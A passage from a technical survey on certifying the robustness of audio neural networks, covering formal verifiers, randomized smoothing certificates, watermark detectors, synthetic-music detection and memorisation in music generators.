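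Such a proof would cover far fewer dimensions than one about the waveform. A filter has 128 numbers for PaSST and 64 for CNN14, however long the clip is. An engineer could add a first layer to the network that takes these numbers as input and applies the filter to one fixed recording. The layer is linear, so the verifier would lose no precision there. Dettmer and colleagues cite work by Hanspal and others, who used existing verifiers in a similar way for image classifiers and perturbations of the images' frequencies.

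Audio is also missing from the contest where verification tools usually compete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 scored benchmarks, none of which contains sound. Its table also lists no recurrent networks, although at least three of the tools support them. The 2026 contest was scheduled for July in Lisbon (VNN-COMP, *7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, 2026), and Ladner and colleagues describe benchmarks for it with an image generator and small vision transformers.

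The closest 2025 benchmark to machine-sound monitoring comes from Collins Aerospace. Its networks take 400 to 800 measurements from sensors on an aircraft component and estimate how much longer the component will last. Some of the properties resemble local robustness, and others require the estimate to move in the right direction when certain measurements change. A similar requirement for a model that monitors pump sounds could be that its fault score never falls when a known grinding noise gets louder.

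The contest's file format would not be a major obstacle to an audio benchmark. The format cannot express sines and cosines in a specification, so a power-grid benchmark includes those functions in the network itself. An audio benchmark could include the front end in the same way, and the perturbation set would then consist of waveforms. The rules allow a benchmark up to six hours in total, which would be enough for about 1,000 spoken digits at DeepPrism's fastest speed, or 47 commands at 458 seconds each.

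### The gap in size

The networks in these proofs are tiny by current standards. From the layer sizes that Ryou and colleagues give, the digit classifier has about 18,000 weights and the command classifier about 43,000. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer has 12 layers of width 768, each with about 12 × 768² weights, for a total of about 85 million, or about 2,000 times as many as the command classifier. Dettmer and colleagues say that current audio classifiers have millions to billions of weights.

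The difference in input size is smaller but still large. An average spoken digit has about 3,000 samples and a command has 8,000, and both networks use ten mel bands. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer typically takes ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz, or 160,000 samples, and uses 128 mel bands.

Whether a proof is possible depends on the types of layers and how much of the input may change, as well as on the number of weights. One photograph classifier in the 2025 contest has 138 million weights, more than the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, but its layers are of types that verifiers handle well, and some of the properties to be proved allow only a single pixel to change. For comparison, PROVER's largest recurrent network, which recognises physical activities from a phone's motion sensors, has four LSTM layers of 256 units, or roughly 2 million weights.

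Attention is harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the 2025 contest have 68,000 to 76,000 weights and divide a small photograph into 4 or 16 patches, so each attention step compares at most 256 pairs of patches. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer divides a ten-second clip into about 1,200 overlapping patches, which gives about 1.4 million pairs. Each pair involves multiplying uncertain quantities, and bounding such products was already the main difficulty in an LSTM with a few thousand of them.

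A siren detector does not need to be that large. A network the size of the command classifier might be enough to recognise a smoke alarm's fixed pattern of beeps. PROVER or DeepPrism would be able to verify such a network on a short clip, although the provable perturbations might be as faint as they were for commands.

### From the proof to the running program

A proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs on a device, as Szász and colleagues showed with networks they had tampered with. The verifiers they tested included DeepPoly, on which PROVER and DeepPrism build. DeepPoly detected two of the hidden changes that depended on the order of additions, but missed a third and the change that depended on numerical precision. Szász and colleagues attribute the two detections to luck, because DeepPoly does not consider every order in which a computer might add.

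Small details of a computing environment can trigger such a change. On a graphics processor, one tampered network labelled 98.11% of images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% of the same images one at a time, because the software added the numbers in a different order.

In an audio classifier, the order of additions can differ even without tampering. PROVER represents the Fourier transform as part of one large matrix multiplication. A phone or a street sensor would normally use the fast Fourier transform, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic with far fewer operations. The two programs add in different orders, so their spectrograms differ slightly.

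The difference is usually negligible. Rounding a number in single precision changes it by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, or −144 dB, which is far below even the −100 dB perturbations in the proofs. The exception is a nearly silent cell of the spectrogram, whose energy is what remains after large positive and negative terms cancel. Rounding errors make up a larger part of that energy, and the logarithm turns them into a visible shift. A classifier with a large margin between its scores would still keep its label, but a proof that guarantees a margin of only 0.000001 would not be safe to rely on.

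Szász and colleagues describe when a verifier could solve the problem, though they do not offer one. Interval bounds are also sound for the running program if the device always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places and so has a known limit on its rounding error. A smoke-alarm detector on a single type of chip could meet these conditions more easily than a music tagger on rented servers, where the hardware and batch size may change from day to day.

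## Statistical certificates for sound classifiers

PROVER and DeepPrism have to bound every operation inside a network. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions on noisy copies of a recording, so it also works on large transformers, but each certificate requires running the network thousands of times.

### The noisy vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard procedure in 2019, and *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reproduces it. The procedure works as follows for a siren recording.

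1. The program adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every sample, runs the network and records the answer. It does this 100 times and takes the most common answer, "siren", as the candidate.
2. It classifies 10,000 new noisy copies and counts the votes for "siren". The copies have to be new, because the votes that selected a class tend to overstate its support.
3. From the count it calculates p, a lower confidence bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that the network would call "siren".
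4. If p is above one half, the program returns "siren" with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a share p of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for 97.7%. If the classifier answers "siren" for 9,900 of the 10,000 copies and the allowed chance of error is 0.001, p is about 98.65% and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.21. With σ = 0.02, the radius is 0.044. The size of a perturbation here is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all samples.

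The formula follows from how little a small shift can change the vote. The noisy copies form a cloud around the recording, and adding a perturbation δ moves the cloud by the length of δ. The vote for "siren" falls fastest if the network's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. Even then, the share of "siren" votes stays at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. This is more than one half for every δ shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument holds for any network.

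The guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, including those an attacker would choose, but it applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the network. The only source of chance is the sampling of votes. With an error level of 0.001 per recording, two out of 2,000 certificates may be wrong on average.

### Certificates for environmental sounds

Park and colleagues applied this procedure to ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds that untrained volunteers classified with 81.3% accuracy, and to a 12-class version of Speech Commands. Their classifier is a small convolutional network with a 64-band log-mel front end. They trained it on recordings with added noise, scaled every clip to the same average level, and used 10,000 votes per certificate.

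The table shows the share of clips with a correct vote and a radius above zero. The SNR compares the clip with the median certified perturbation, so a lower SNR means a stronger certificate.

| σ | ESC-50, certified correct | ESC-50, median SNR | Commands, certified correct | Commands, median SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 68.70% | 90.97 dB | 92.25% | 83.98 dB |
| 0.005 | 68.53% | 84.95 dB | 92.55% | 77.96 dB |
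| 0.01 | 68.17% | 78.93 dB | 92.65% | 71.94 dB |
| 0.02 | 65.53% | 72.91 dB | 92.10% | 65.92 dB |

Using eight times as much noise lowered the percentage by about three points on ESC-50 and by almost nothing on spoken commands. The ESC-50 drop is roughly the size of the variation between training runs and test folds. These percentages do not measure how robust the classifier is, because a clip with a radius of one billionth counts as much as one with the largest possible radius.

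### Radii set by the number of votes

The median radius at σ = 0.0025 is 0.007996 on both datasets. The medians match because this is the largest radius the procedure could have produced.

If all 10,000 votes go to one class, the lower confidence bound on its share is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 99.931%. The bound is below 100% because a class with slightly less than full support could also win every vote. Φ⁻¹ of the bound is 3.1986, and multiplying by σ = 0.0025 gives a radius of 0.007996. The medians at the other three noise levels are also 3.1986σ, so at least half of the clips behind each median had a unanimous vote, and their true radii may be much larger.

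Increasing the number of votes from 10,000 to 100,000 would take ten times the computation but raise the largest possible radius by only 19%, from 3.20σ to 3.81σ. Raising σ enlarges the radius with far less computation, as long as the network can still recognise the sounds. Accuracy had barely fallen at σ = 0.02, so Park and colleagues could probably have certified larger perturbations by adding more noise.

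The identical radii correspond to SNRs that differ by 7 dB, which Park and colleagues attribute to the energy of the waveforms. More precisely, the difference comes from the duration of the clips. Their SNR figures fit clips scaled to a root-mean-square amplitude of 1. The Euclidean norm of such a clip is the square root of its number of samples, so it is 126 for a one-second command and 283 for a five-second ESC-50 clip. These norms differ by a factor of √5, which is 10·log₁₀(5) = 6.99 dB, whatever sounds the clips contain.

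Longer clips make this kind of certificate much weaker. With 10,000 votes, the largest certifiable perturbation of a five-second clip at 16 kHz is always 39 dB quieter than the noise that the network has to withstand during the vote. For a 30-second music clip at GTZAN's sampling rate, the difference is 48 dB. Certifying a five-second siren against perturbations at an SNR of 20 dB would therefore require adding noise 19 dB louder than the siren.

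### What 91 dB means for a listener or a microphone

At an SNR of 91 dB, the clip's amplitude is about 35,000 times the perturbation's. If a smoke alarm reaches a listener at 85 dB, the perturbation is at −6 dB, below the quietest tone that a person with good hearing can detect. A quiet bedroom has a background level of around 30 dB, and the electronic noise of an ordinary phone microphone is similar, so the phone could not record the perturbation separately from its own noise.

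The certified radius can even be smaller than the rounding error in a sound file. If a clip's RMS level is a tenth of full scale, rounding its samples to 16 bits produces noise at an SNR of about 81 dB, roughly three times the amplitude the certificate allows. The rounding noise falls within the radius only for clips whose RMS level is above about a third of full scale.

The perturbation can be louder if it is brief. The radius limits total energy, so an attacker could put all of it into one sample and change that sample by 0.8% of the clip's RMS level. The resulting click would still be very faint, at 42 dB below that level.

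Attacks and ordinary noise are far louder than the perturbations these certificates cover. *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020) reports an attack that gave a speaker recogniser a 99.2% error rate, with signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) as high as 57.2 dB. At that SNR, the perturbation's amplitude is nearly 50 times that covered by the 91 dB certificate and six times that covered by the 73 dB one. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) tests ordinary noise at SNRs of 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB, and reports that noise at 10 dB had little effect on the overall accuracy of speech recognisers.

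The certificates still cover larger changes than many deterministic proofs do. For a spoken command that peaks at eight times its RMS level, the largest radius at σ = 0.02 includes every change of up to −84 dB relative to the peak. The deterministic verifier DeepPrism certified 30% of correctly labelled commands at −90 dB and 6% at −80 dB, although its network chose among 35 words rather than 12.

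### Noise on the spectrogram

Adding the noise to the log-mel spectrogram instead of the waveform gives an apparently better result on ESC-50. At σ = 0.02, Park and colleagues certified 68.42% of clips with noise on the spectrogram and 65.53% with noise on the waveform. On spoken commands, noise on the spectrogram did worse, with 91.59% against 92.10%.

These percentages describe different guarantees. A certificate from noisy spectrograms covers grids of numbers, many of which do not correspond to any sound, and it does not directly give a radius for the waveform. The value of σ also has a different meaning for spectrograms than for waveforms. If the front end uses natural logarithms, a change of 0.02 in a cell changes its energy by 0.09 dB, so the network only has to withstand a nearly imperceptible change in each cell.

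The resulting radius covers only tiny changes in gain. A gain change adds the same constant to all of the roughly 32,000 cells in a five-second spectrogram, so small changes in each cell add up to a long vector. Even the largest possible radius at σ = 0.02 would cover a gain change of only about 0.0016 dB. Certificates on the waveform cover up to 0.002 dB.

In practice, Park and colleagues' classifier does not need a certificate for gain, because it scales each recording to a fixed RMS level before classifying it. A recording and a copy at twice the volume become identical unless the microphone distorts or rounding matters. A designer can therefore guarantee this property with simple algebra, while a statistical certificate hardly covers it.

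### Clipping and peak normalisation

Audio software often clips samples, limiting them to the range from −1 to 1. When Park and colleagues clipped each noisy copy before classifying it, certified accuracy at σ = 0.0025 fell from 68.70% to 53.70% on ESC-50 and from 92.25% to 80.05% on spoken commands.

The certificates remain valid, but they cover a program that clips its input and then classifies it. An operator whose device clips its input would want a certificate for this combination. Clipping changes the classifier and leaves the set of waveforms the same, as Park and colleagues correctly derive, although they write in their discussion of the results that it changes the set of perturbations being certified.

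The loss of accuracy comes mostly from clipping rather than noise. A recording with an RMS level of 1 has many samples beyond 1, and clipping cuts off the excess. Park and colleagues report that clipping made the total change to an ESC-50 recording about 231 times as large as the noise alone. Since the noise is 0.25% of the recording's amplitude, the total change is about 58%, or a third of the recording's energy. The network apparently trained on undistorted sound and then had to classify heavily distorted sound. If the program had scaled recordings to an RMS level of 0.1, clipping would have left most of them almost unchanged.

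Their result for peak normalisation is harder to explain. According to the published formula, the program multiplies each noisy copy by

(peak of the clean clip) ÷ (peak of the noisy copy).

With σ = 0.0025, noise moves the peak by a few thousandths. For a clip that peaks at 8, the ratio is within about 0.1% of 1, so rescaling should make the total change at most a few per cent larger than the noise. Park and colleagues report that the total change was 351 times as large as the noise on both datasets.

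That figure fits another common meaning of peak normalisation, dividing each copy by its own peak so that the loudest sample becomes 1. If a clip with an RMS level of 1 peaks at 8.2, this reduces its amplitude by 87.8%, and 0.878 ÷ 0.0025 is about 351. The code probably did this instead of what the formula describes. The factor would then mostly measure a change of volume, and Park and colleagues' claim that peak normalisation distorts the perturbation by orders of magnitude would depend on the scale they chose for the clips.

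These problems support their main recommendation, that researchers report where they add the noise, how they set the gain, what happens to the sound afterwards, and both the radius and the SNR. Without the gain, a reader of this study could not have known that 0.007996 meant 91 dB or that clipping would damage most clips.

### Speech recognition and speaker recognition

The vote works poorly for speech recognition because a network can transcribe a sentence in a vast number of ways. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021), 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produced 100 different transcriptions, so none had a majority. Olivier and Raj voted on each word instead, using ROVER, an older program that aligns several transcriptions.

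Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee that does not require the transcriptions to match. It uses a reference sentence and a limit on the word error rate, which is the number of word changes needed to correct a transcription divided by the length of the reference. If the transcription of a noisy copy stays below the limit with probability at least p, then it still does so more than half the time under any perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). The limit has to be chosen with care, because a transcription of a ten-word instruction could leave out "not" and have an error rate of only 10%.

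Olivier and Raj did not compute such certificates, because thousands of runs per sentence would take too much computation with large speech recognisers. They tested their defence with attacks instead. To produce a particular false transcription, an attacker needed noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB against the undefended DeepSpeech2 model and 14 dB against the version with noise training and voting. Olivier and Raj consider noise hard to hear when this ratio is above 20 to 25 dB, so the defence forced the attacker to use audible noise. It also raised the word error rate on unaltered speech from 8% to 11%.

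Speaker recognition differs because a bank or a phone must be able to add users without retraining the network. The network turns a voice into a vector, and the system chooses the enrolled person whose stored vector is closest. In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024) average the vectors of many noisy copies of a recording. They calculate a confidence interval for the distance between this average and each enrolled person's vector, and derive a certified radius from the gap between the two smallest distances. They test the method on the VoxCeleb collections of celebrity voices, using one, five or ten recordings to enrol each speaker.

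Korzh and colleagues believed they were the first to present provable robustness for speaker recognition. However, Jacoby and colleagues had proved more limited properties of speaker recognition networks in 2020, and Pal and Johnson's vowel networks also identified speakers.

All these methods depend on how well the network performs on noisy input. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, put a denoiser in front of a speech-command classifier so that the classifier needs no retraining. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a generator that makes sound by removing noise in stages. They report certified accuracy more than 5% higher than the methods they compared it with. In their tests against attacks, denoising the waveform worked better than denoising the spectrogram. The certificate covers the denoiser and the classifier together, and the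 denoiser adds computation to every vote.

### Gain, filters and echoes

A radius around a waveform is poorly suited to the changes a sound undergoes on its way to a microphone. For example, delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by one sample at 16 kHz changes the waveform by 39% of its amplitude, an SNR of about 8 dB, although nobody would notice the delay.

An engineer can test delays exhaustively instead of using statistics. There are 16,001 whole-sample delays between half a second early and half a second late, and a program can run the network on a recording at every one of them. This would be a proof for that recording and those delays, and it would take little longer than computing one of Park and colleagues' certificates.

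Changes with continuous settings, such as gain or a filter's cutoff, are harder to cover completely. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) bound how often a classifier that distinguishes real from generated speech fails when the settings are random. They tested it on 300 recordings that it had labelled correctly, drawing 20,000 random settings per recording for most changes and 6,000 for background noise. The table gives the share of recordings for which they bounded the probability of a wrong answer below 1%.

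| Change | Range of settings | Recordings certified |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | cutoff 2.5 to 3 kHz | 99% |
| Gain | −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% |
| Gain | −10 to +20 dB | 89.3% |
| High-pass filter | cutoff 0.5 to 1 kHz | 87.3% |
| Time stretch | factor of 0.75 to 1.35 | 84% |
| Gain, low-pass filter and hiss together | smaller gain range, same filter | 61.7% |
| Pitch shift | up to 6 semitones either way | 61.3% |
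| Background noise | SNR 15 to 30 dB | 38.7% |
| Reverberation | recorded room echoes | 8.7% |

These changes are large enough to occur in practice, and listeners would notice most of them. But the guarantee is weaker than a certified radius because it allows failures. If a gain range is 20 dB wide and the classifier fails within a band of 0.1 dB, random settings cause an error one time in 200, and the recording can still pass. An attacker who found the band could use it every time. For a factory microphone with no attacker, the average error rate matters more, provided that the range and distribution of settings resemble those in the factory.

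The low figures for noise and reverberation may be due as much to the method as to the classifier. Kushnir and colleagues discard a bound if its estimated chance of being wrong exceeds one in two million. For reverberation, that chance averaged 24% across recordings, which means many recordings failed because the sample was too small for the bound. The researchers acknowledge that loose bounds are difficult to distinguish from real weakness in the classifier.

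Their strictest results depend on an assumption. For the narrower gain range, they report that 98.7% of recordings have an error probability below 1 in 100,000, based on 20,000 trials per recording and with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake. Counting errors could not support this, because a classifier that fails once in 10,000 settings would still get through 20,000 trials without an error 13.5% of the time.

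Kushnir and colleagues reach the smaller number by using the model's confidence scores as well as its answers. This requires a bound on how much a function of those scores varies, which they estimate from the same sample with an approximation devised for bell-shaped data. The sample may miss a rare setting that causes a confident error, and the estimate would then be too low. The 1% results are safer because, if all 20,000 answers are correct, simple counting bounds the error probability at 0.07%, with the same one-in-a-million chance that the bound is wrong.

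Kushnir and colleagues also bounded how often the classifier accepts speech from particular generators as real. For ElevenLabs, a commercial speech generator, the bound was 33%, and it fell to 20% after further training on that generator's output. The 20% bound has an estimated 0.4% chance of being wrong, far above their target of one in a million. Both bounds are upper limits, so the classifier may do considerably better.

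The same method would work for music because it requires only a classifier and a way to alter recordings. A researcher could stretch a waltz by random amounts and bound how often a rhythm classifier changes its label. Sturm reduced one such classifier to guessing with slight tempo changes, so it should fail this test.

### Conformal reachability

Tumlin and colleagues added another statistical method to version 3 of the NNV toolbox. It produces a reachable set by sampling, in four steps.

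1. The program draws random inputs from the perturbation set and runs the network on them.
2. It trains a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network on those inputs.
3. It draws 9,230 further inputs and measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the network's.
4. It computes a star set for the surrogate and enlarges it by a margin based on those errors.

The program then checks the enlarged star against the specification as it would check an ordinary one. Choosing the margin this way is called conformal inference. It gives at least 99.9% confidence, over the random draw of the 9,230 inputs, that a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of giving an output inside the enlarged star. This guarantee requires 9,230 inputs if one of the measured errors may exceed the margin, or about 6,900 if none may.

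The method's running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run. Tumlin and colleagues used it on TinyYOLO, a network that locates objects in photographs, and verified three properties in about two minutes each. They did not test it on sound. The sampling does not depend on the type of layer, so the method could in principle be used with the Audio Spectrogram Transformer once the toolbox supports attention.

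For a siren detector under attack, this guarantee would be much weaker than a smoothing certificate of the same size. An adversarial example can be so rare among random inputs that thousands of samples miss it. Random noise is also far less effective than a deliberate change at causing errors, so a detector could pass a conformal test at a given loudness and still fail against a much quieter attack. The conformal method is better than smoothing when there is no attacker and the output is more than a single label, such as the start and end times of every sound in a recording.

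## Tests of audio generators, and what could be proved about them

Most evidence about audio generators comes from tests of their output and of the programs that examine it, such as detectors of watermarks or synthetic music. These programs are classifiers, so certificates for classifiers can apply to them too.

### Watermarks after editing and compression

An embedder adds a faint pattern, called a watermark, to a recording, and a detector checks for it later. Some watermarks also carry a short message, often 16 bits, that identifies the generator or the user. Finding the watermark is called detection, and reading the message is called attribution. Attribution is harder because one wrong bit can identify the wrong user.

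Studies of new watermarks often compare them with two older ones, AudioSeal and WavMark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a test of both on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips for each kind of edit. Both were perfect on unedited clips and on clips with the volume raised. One kind of filter reduced AudioSeal's accuracy to 61% but left WavMark's at 100%. With another, AudioSeal's accuracy was 99%, but WavMark's fell to 50% because its detector called every clip marked.

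Even these figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each edit separately. A streaming service does not know how a file was edited, so it needs one threshold for all files. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the researchers set the threshold on separate recordings, aiming for 1% false alarms, and kept it fixed for every change they made to 2,000 speech clips.

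Studies disagree about how well AudioSeal withstands filtering. In the tests in *P2Mark* (2025) and *AWARE* (2025), it did badly against a type of filter that it had withstood 99% of the time in earlier testing. These two studies measured how much of the watermark's message survived, which is a stricter test than detection, and they may have used stronger filters.

The table gives results from *XAttnMark* (2025) and *StreamMark* (2026), which each introduce a new watermark.

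| Watermark | Change to the clip | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAttnMark | Speed change | Detection | 99.5% (most others 50–60%) |
| XAttnMark | EnCodec, a neural codec | Detection | 96.5% (most others 50–60%) |
| XAttnMark | MP3 and AAC compression | Attribution | 98–100% (AudioSeal under 60%) |
| XAttnMark | Cropping | Attribution | 100% (AudioSeal 12%) |
| StreamMark | 70% of the clip missing | Message recovery | 99.97% |
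| StreamMark | Opus, a codec for online calls | Message recovery | over 99.89% |
| StreamMark | MP3 at 8 kilobits a second | Message recovery | 87.26% |

All these figures come from the watermarks' own developers. By contrast, *SoK* (2025), an independent comparison, places AudioSeal among the four most robust schemes and finds it robust to MP3 compression. The two results may be compatible if the independent test counted correct bits rather than intact messages. If 95% of bits are correct and errors are independent, a 16-bit message arrives intact 44% of the time. If StreamMark's 87.26% is also a share of correct bits, a 16-bit message would arrive intact about one time in nine.

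Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again combines noise, echoes, filtering and a slight change of speed. A mark that survives each of these alone may not survive them together. Kushnir and colleagues, for example, could certify far fewer recordings against gain, filtering and hiss combined than against gain or filtering alone.

### Watermarks in the choice of tokens

Many generators first produce tokens, which are code numbers for short pieces of sound, and a neural codec turns them into a waveform. A generator can mark its output by choosing some tokens more often. Suppose a secret rule puts half of all tokens on a list, and the generator picks listed tokens 60% of the time instead of 50%. In 1,000 tokens, the detector counts about 600 from the list, which is 6.3 standard deviations above the 500 expected in unmarked sound. The p-value, which is the chance of a count at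 least this high in unmarked sound, is about 1 in 10 billion.

*MARC* (2026) explains that passing the sound through another neural codec can change the tokens and shift their alignment. If 30% of the tokens change at random, the expected count falls to 570 and the p-value rises to about 1 in 200,000. That is still strong evidence, but it would be much weaker for a short clip with fewer tokens.

*Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) reports such p-values for two speech generators as negative base-10 logarithms, so a score of 2 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1%. On CosyVoice3, a basic token watermark averaged 1.6, too low for detection at that rate, while the paper's improved version averaged 13.9. On Spark-TTS, the scores were 9.2 and 17.8.

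A false-alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for a streaming service. Deezer receives about 95,000 tracks a day that are not fully generated, so a detector with that rate would wrongly flag about 950 of them daily. At a rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag about one every ten days.

Repetition in music can make these p-values far too small. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, but a producer may build a track from one loop played eight times. If the codec gives each repetition the same tokens, 1,000 tokens contain only 125 independent ones. An unmarked track would then reach a count of 600 more than once in 100 tries, rather than the once in 10 billion that the calculation gives. A detector for music would have to count each repeated passage only once.

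### Certificates for watermark detectors

Randomized smoothing can certify that a detector will still find a watermark after any sufficiently small change to the signal. Hayes, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) did this for images in *Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media*. They created each watermark much like an adversarial example, by optimising a small change to the image to maximise the detector's confidence that a watermark is present. They ran the certification on 200 watermarked photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. For nearly all the photographs, the watermark remained detectable under any change whose Euclidean length is below 1.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

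Hayes and colleagues tested the same design on speech without computing certificates. They made 100 random variations of each of 200 marked utterances, and the detector was right more than 99% of the time even with 78% of the audio silenced. Listeners rated marked speech 4.53 out of 5 and unmarked speech 4.60.

The certified radius of a watermark has a strict upper limit. Let x be the original clip and x + w the marked one. If the detector gives the right answer for both, its answer changes somewhere between them, so no certificate for the marked clip can reach as far as x. The radius R must therefore satisfy

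R < ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the watermark itself. An inaudible mark can be certified only against changes with less energy than the mark. In the image test, each value could change by up to 20/255. For photographs of the usual 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, the mark could be up to 30 units long, about 20 times the certified 1.5.

A similar estimate is possible for speech. The nearly inaudible mark changed each sample by at most 0.0004, and detection stayed above 99% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the detector is right on 99% of the noisy copies of a clip, the certified radius is 0.01 × 2.33 = 0.023. The mark's L2 norm can reach 0.113 in a five-second clip at 16 kHz, so the certificate would only cover changes at least about 14 dB quieter than the loudest permitted mark.

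*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) extends smoothing to watermarks that carry messages and covers both forged and lost marks. Its conclusion lists audio as future work. *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to text. No certificate for an audio watermark appears to have been published. The noise for one would be best added to the waveform because, as Park and colleagues point out, a certificate covers only the space that receives the noise.

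Compression and speed changes alter a waveform much more than an inaudible watermark does, so a guarantee within a fixed radius of the waveform cannot cover them. But each has few settings to vary. A provider could compress each output at all 14 standard MP3 bit rates and run the detector on every version, which would be a complete check for that output and encoder. For a continuous range of speeds, testing a random sample could bound the average failure rate, as Kushnir and colleagues did for their speech classifier.

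### Detectors of synthetic music

Most generators do not leave a mark that everyone can read, so Deezer and others look for unintended traces, such as the regular peaks that waveform-building networks leave in the spectrum. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing detectors find these traces almost perfectly in untouched tracks but fail badly when somebody changes the speed or pitch. Deezer, whose researchers took part in that work, had already listed altered audio and unseen generators as open problems in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025).

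The collapse has a simple explanation. Playing a track 5% faster moves a peak from 1,000 to 1,050 Hz and another from 4,000 to 4,200 Hz, so a detector that looks for fixed frequencies misses both. On a logarithmic frequency axis, both peaks move by the same distance, because

log(1.05f) = log f + log 1.05.

The new detector by Dugelay and colleagues slides one learned pattern along this axis and keeps the best match. Moving all the peaks together moves the best match without changing its strength, and the position of the match gives an estimate of how much the speed changed.

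This design, like scaling every clip to the same volume, guarantees a property through algebra, without a verifier. The guarantee is exact only on an infinite, continuous axis. In a real spectrogram, peaks can move off the edge or fall between two cells. A verifier could handle the remaining error more easily than it handles most perturbations, because a single number describes a speed change. But a detector that misses a generator's output at normal speed will also miss it at other speeds.

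*MusicDET* (Han, Wang and Gui, 2026) reports that detectors trained on generated examples often degrade severely on music from generators not represented in their training data. Its detector, trained only on real music, estimates how probable a track's features would be in a real recording and flags tracks with improbable features. It consistently beat ordinary detectors on two public collections, especially on unseen generators. A real track can also have improbable features, perhaps because it uses a rare instrument or comes from a worn 1920s record, so the false-alarm rate on unusual music matters as much as the improvement over ordinary detectors.

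Nobody can prove that a detector will recognise next year's generators, because nobody can define the set of sounds they will produce.

If the generated tracks in a test collection are mostly electronic and the human ones mostly acoustic, a detector can score well just by recognising style, which would make it a "horse" in Sturm's sense. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) reduces this risk by captioning human tracks and using the captions as prompts for the generators, so that both halves of the collection cover similar styles. It also includes tracks made jointly by people and AI, for which a yes-or-no label is often inadequate.

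### How often music models reproduce recordings

Few developers measure how often their music generators reproduce training data, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). It names YuE, which makes songs from lyrics, as an exception among major releases.

The developers of Stable Audio also looked for copies. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) describes the procedure.

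1. They found 5,566 recordings that occurred more than once in the training set, since models are more likely to memorise repeated material.
2. They generated music from the prompts that belonged to those recordings, and from 586 outside prompts.
3. A network turned every piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how it sounds, and a program picked the 50 pieces closest to the training data.
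4. They listened to the 50 and found no copies.

*Stable Audio Open* (2024) reports a similar search with 11,000 random prompts from the training set, also without finding a copy.

If each of the 5,566 prompts produced one piece and any copy would have been among the 50, the average rate of copying is below about 1 in 1,860, with 95% confidence. The second condition is doubtful because an embedding may place 50 similar drum loops closer to the training data than a real copy of a song. The tutorial cites work by Bralios and colleagues in which comparing mel spectrograms revealed memorised sounds more reliably than comparing embeddings.

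Other models do copy their training data. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) notes that the developers of Meta's MusicGen found both exact and partial memorisation. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) describes a study by Roh and colleagues, which found that a song's exact lyrics could make YuE reproduce the song, and that lyric filters did not reliably prevent this in commercial models such as Suno. The Munich court case over Suno also involved complete lyrics.

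These results are consistent with Stable Audio's, because lyrics identify one song while "slow piano with strings" fits thousands. A rate of copying is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompts. Testing with random prompts estimates how often ordinary users receive copies, and testing with prompts that identify a song shows what the model can reproduce. Even the ordinary rate can matter at scale. At 1 in 1,860, a service whose users make 7 million tracks a day would produce nearly 3,800 copies in that time.

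Bralios and colleagues also found that models memorise more when their training sets are smaller. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) introduces a method for steering diffusion models away from memorised content during generation. The tutorial reports that this method reduced copying in an open model. The method makes copies less frequent but does not rule them out.

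### Dropped and invented words

The FastSpeech test for skipped and repeated words used only 50 sentences. A modern generator might get them all right, but its true failure rate on such sentences could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 sentences without a mistake.

Checking many recordings by ear is slow, so testers use speech recognition, which also makes mistakes. Suppose a generator drops one word in 1,000 and the recogniser mishears 3 in 100. Comparing the transcript with the original text will flag about 31 words in every 1,000, of which one is a real error. A person can listen to the flagged passages, but a dropped word won't be flagged if the recogniser filled it in because the sentence seemed incomplete without it. Recognisers trained to produce fluent text are most likely to do this with short words, including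 "not".

### Requirements that a program can enforce

Some guarantees about a generator need no proof about its network. The simplest is a limit on the output level. A limiter after the generator replaces every sample x by

max(−c, min(c, x)),

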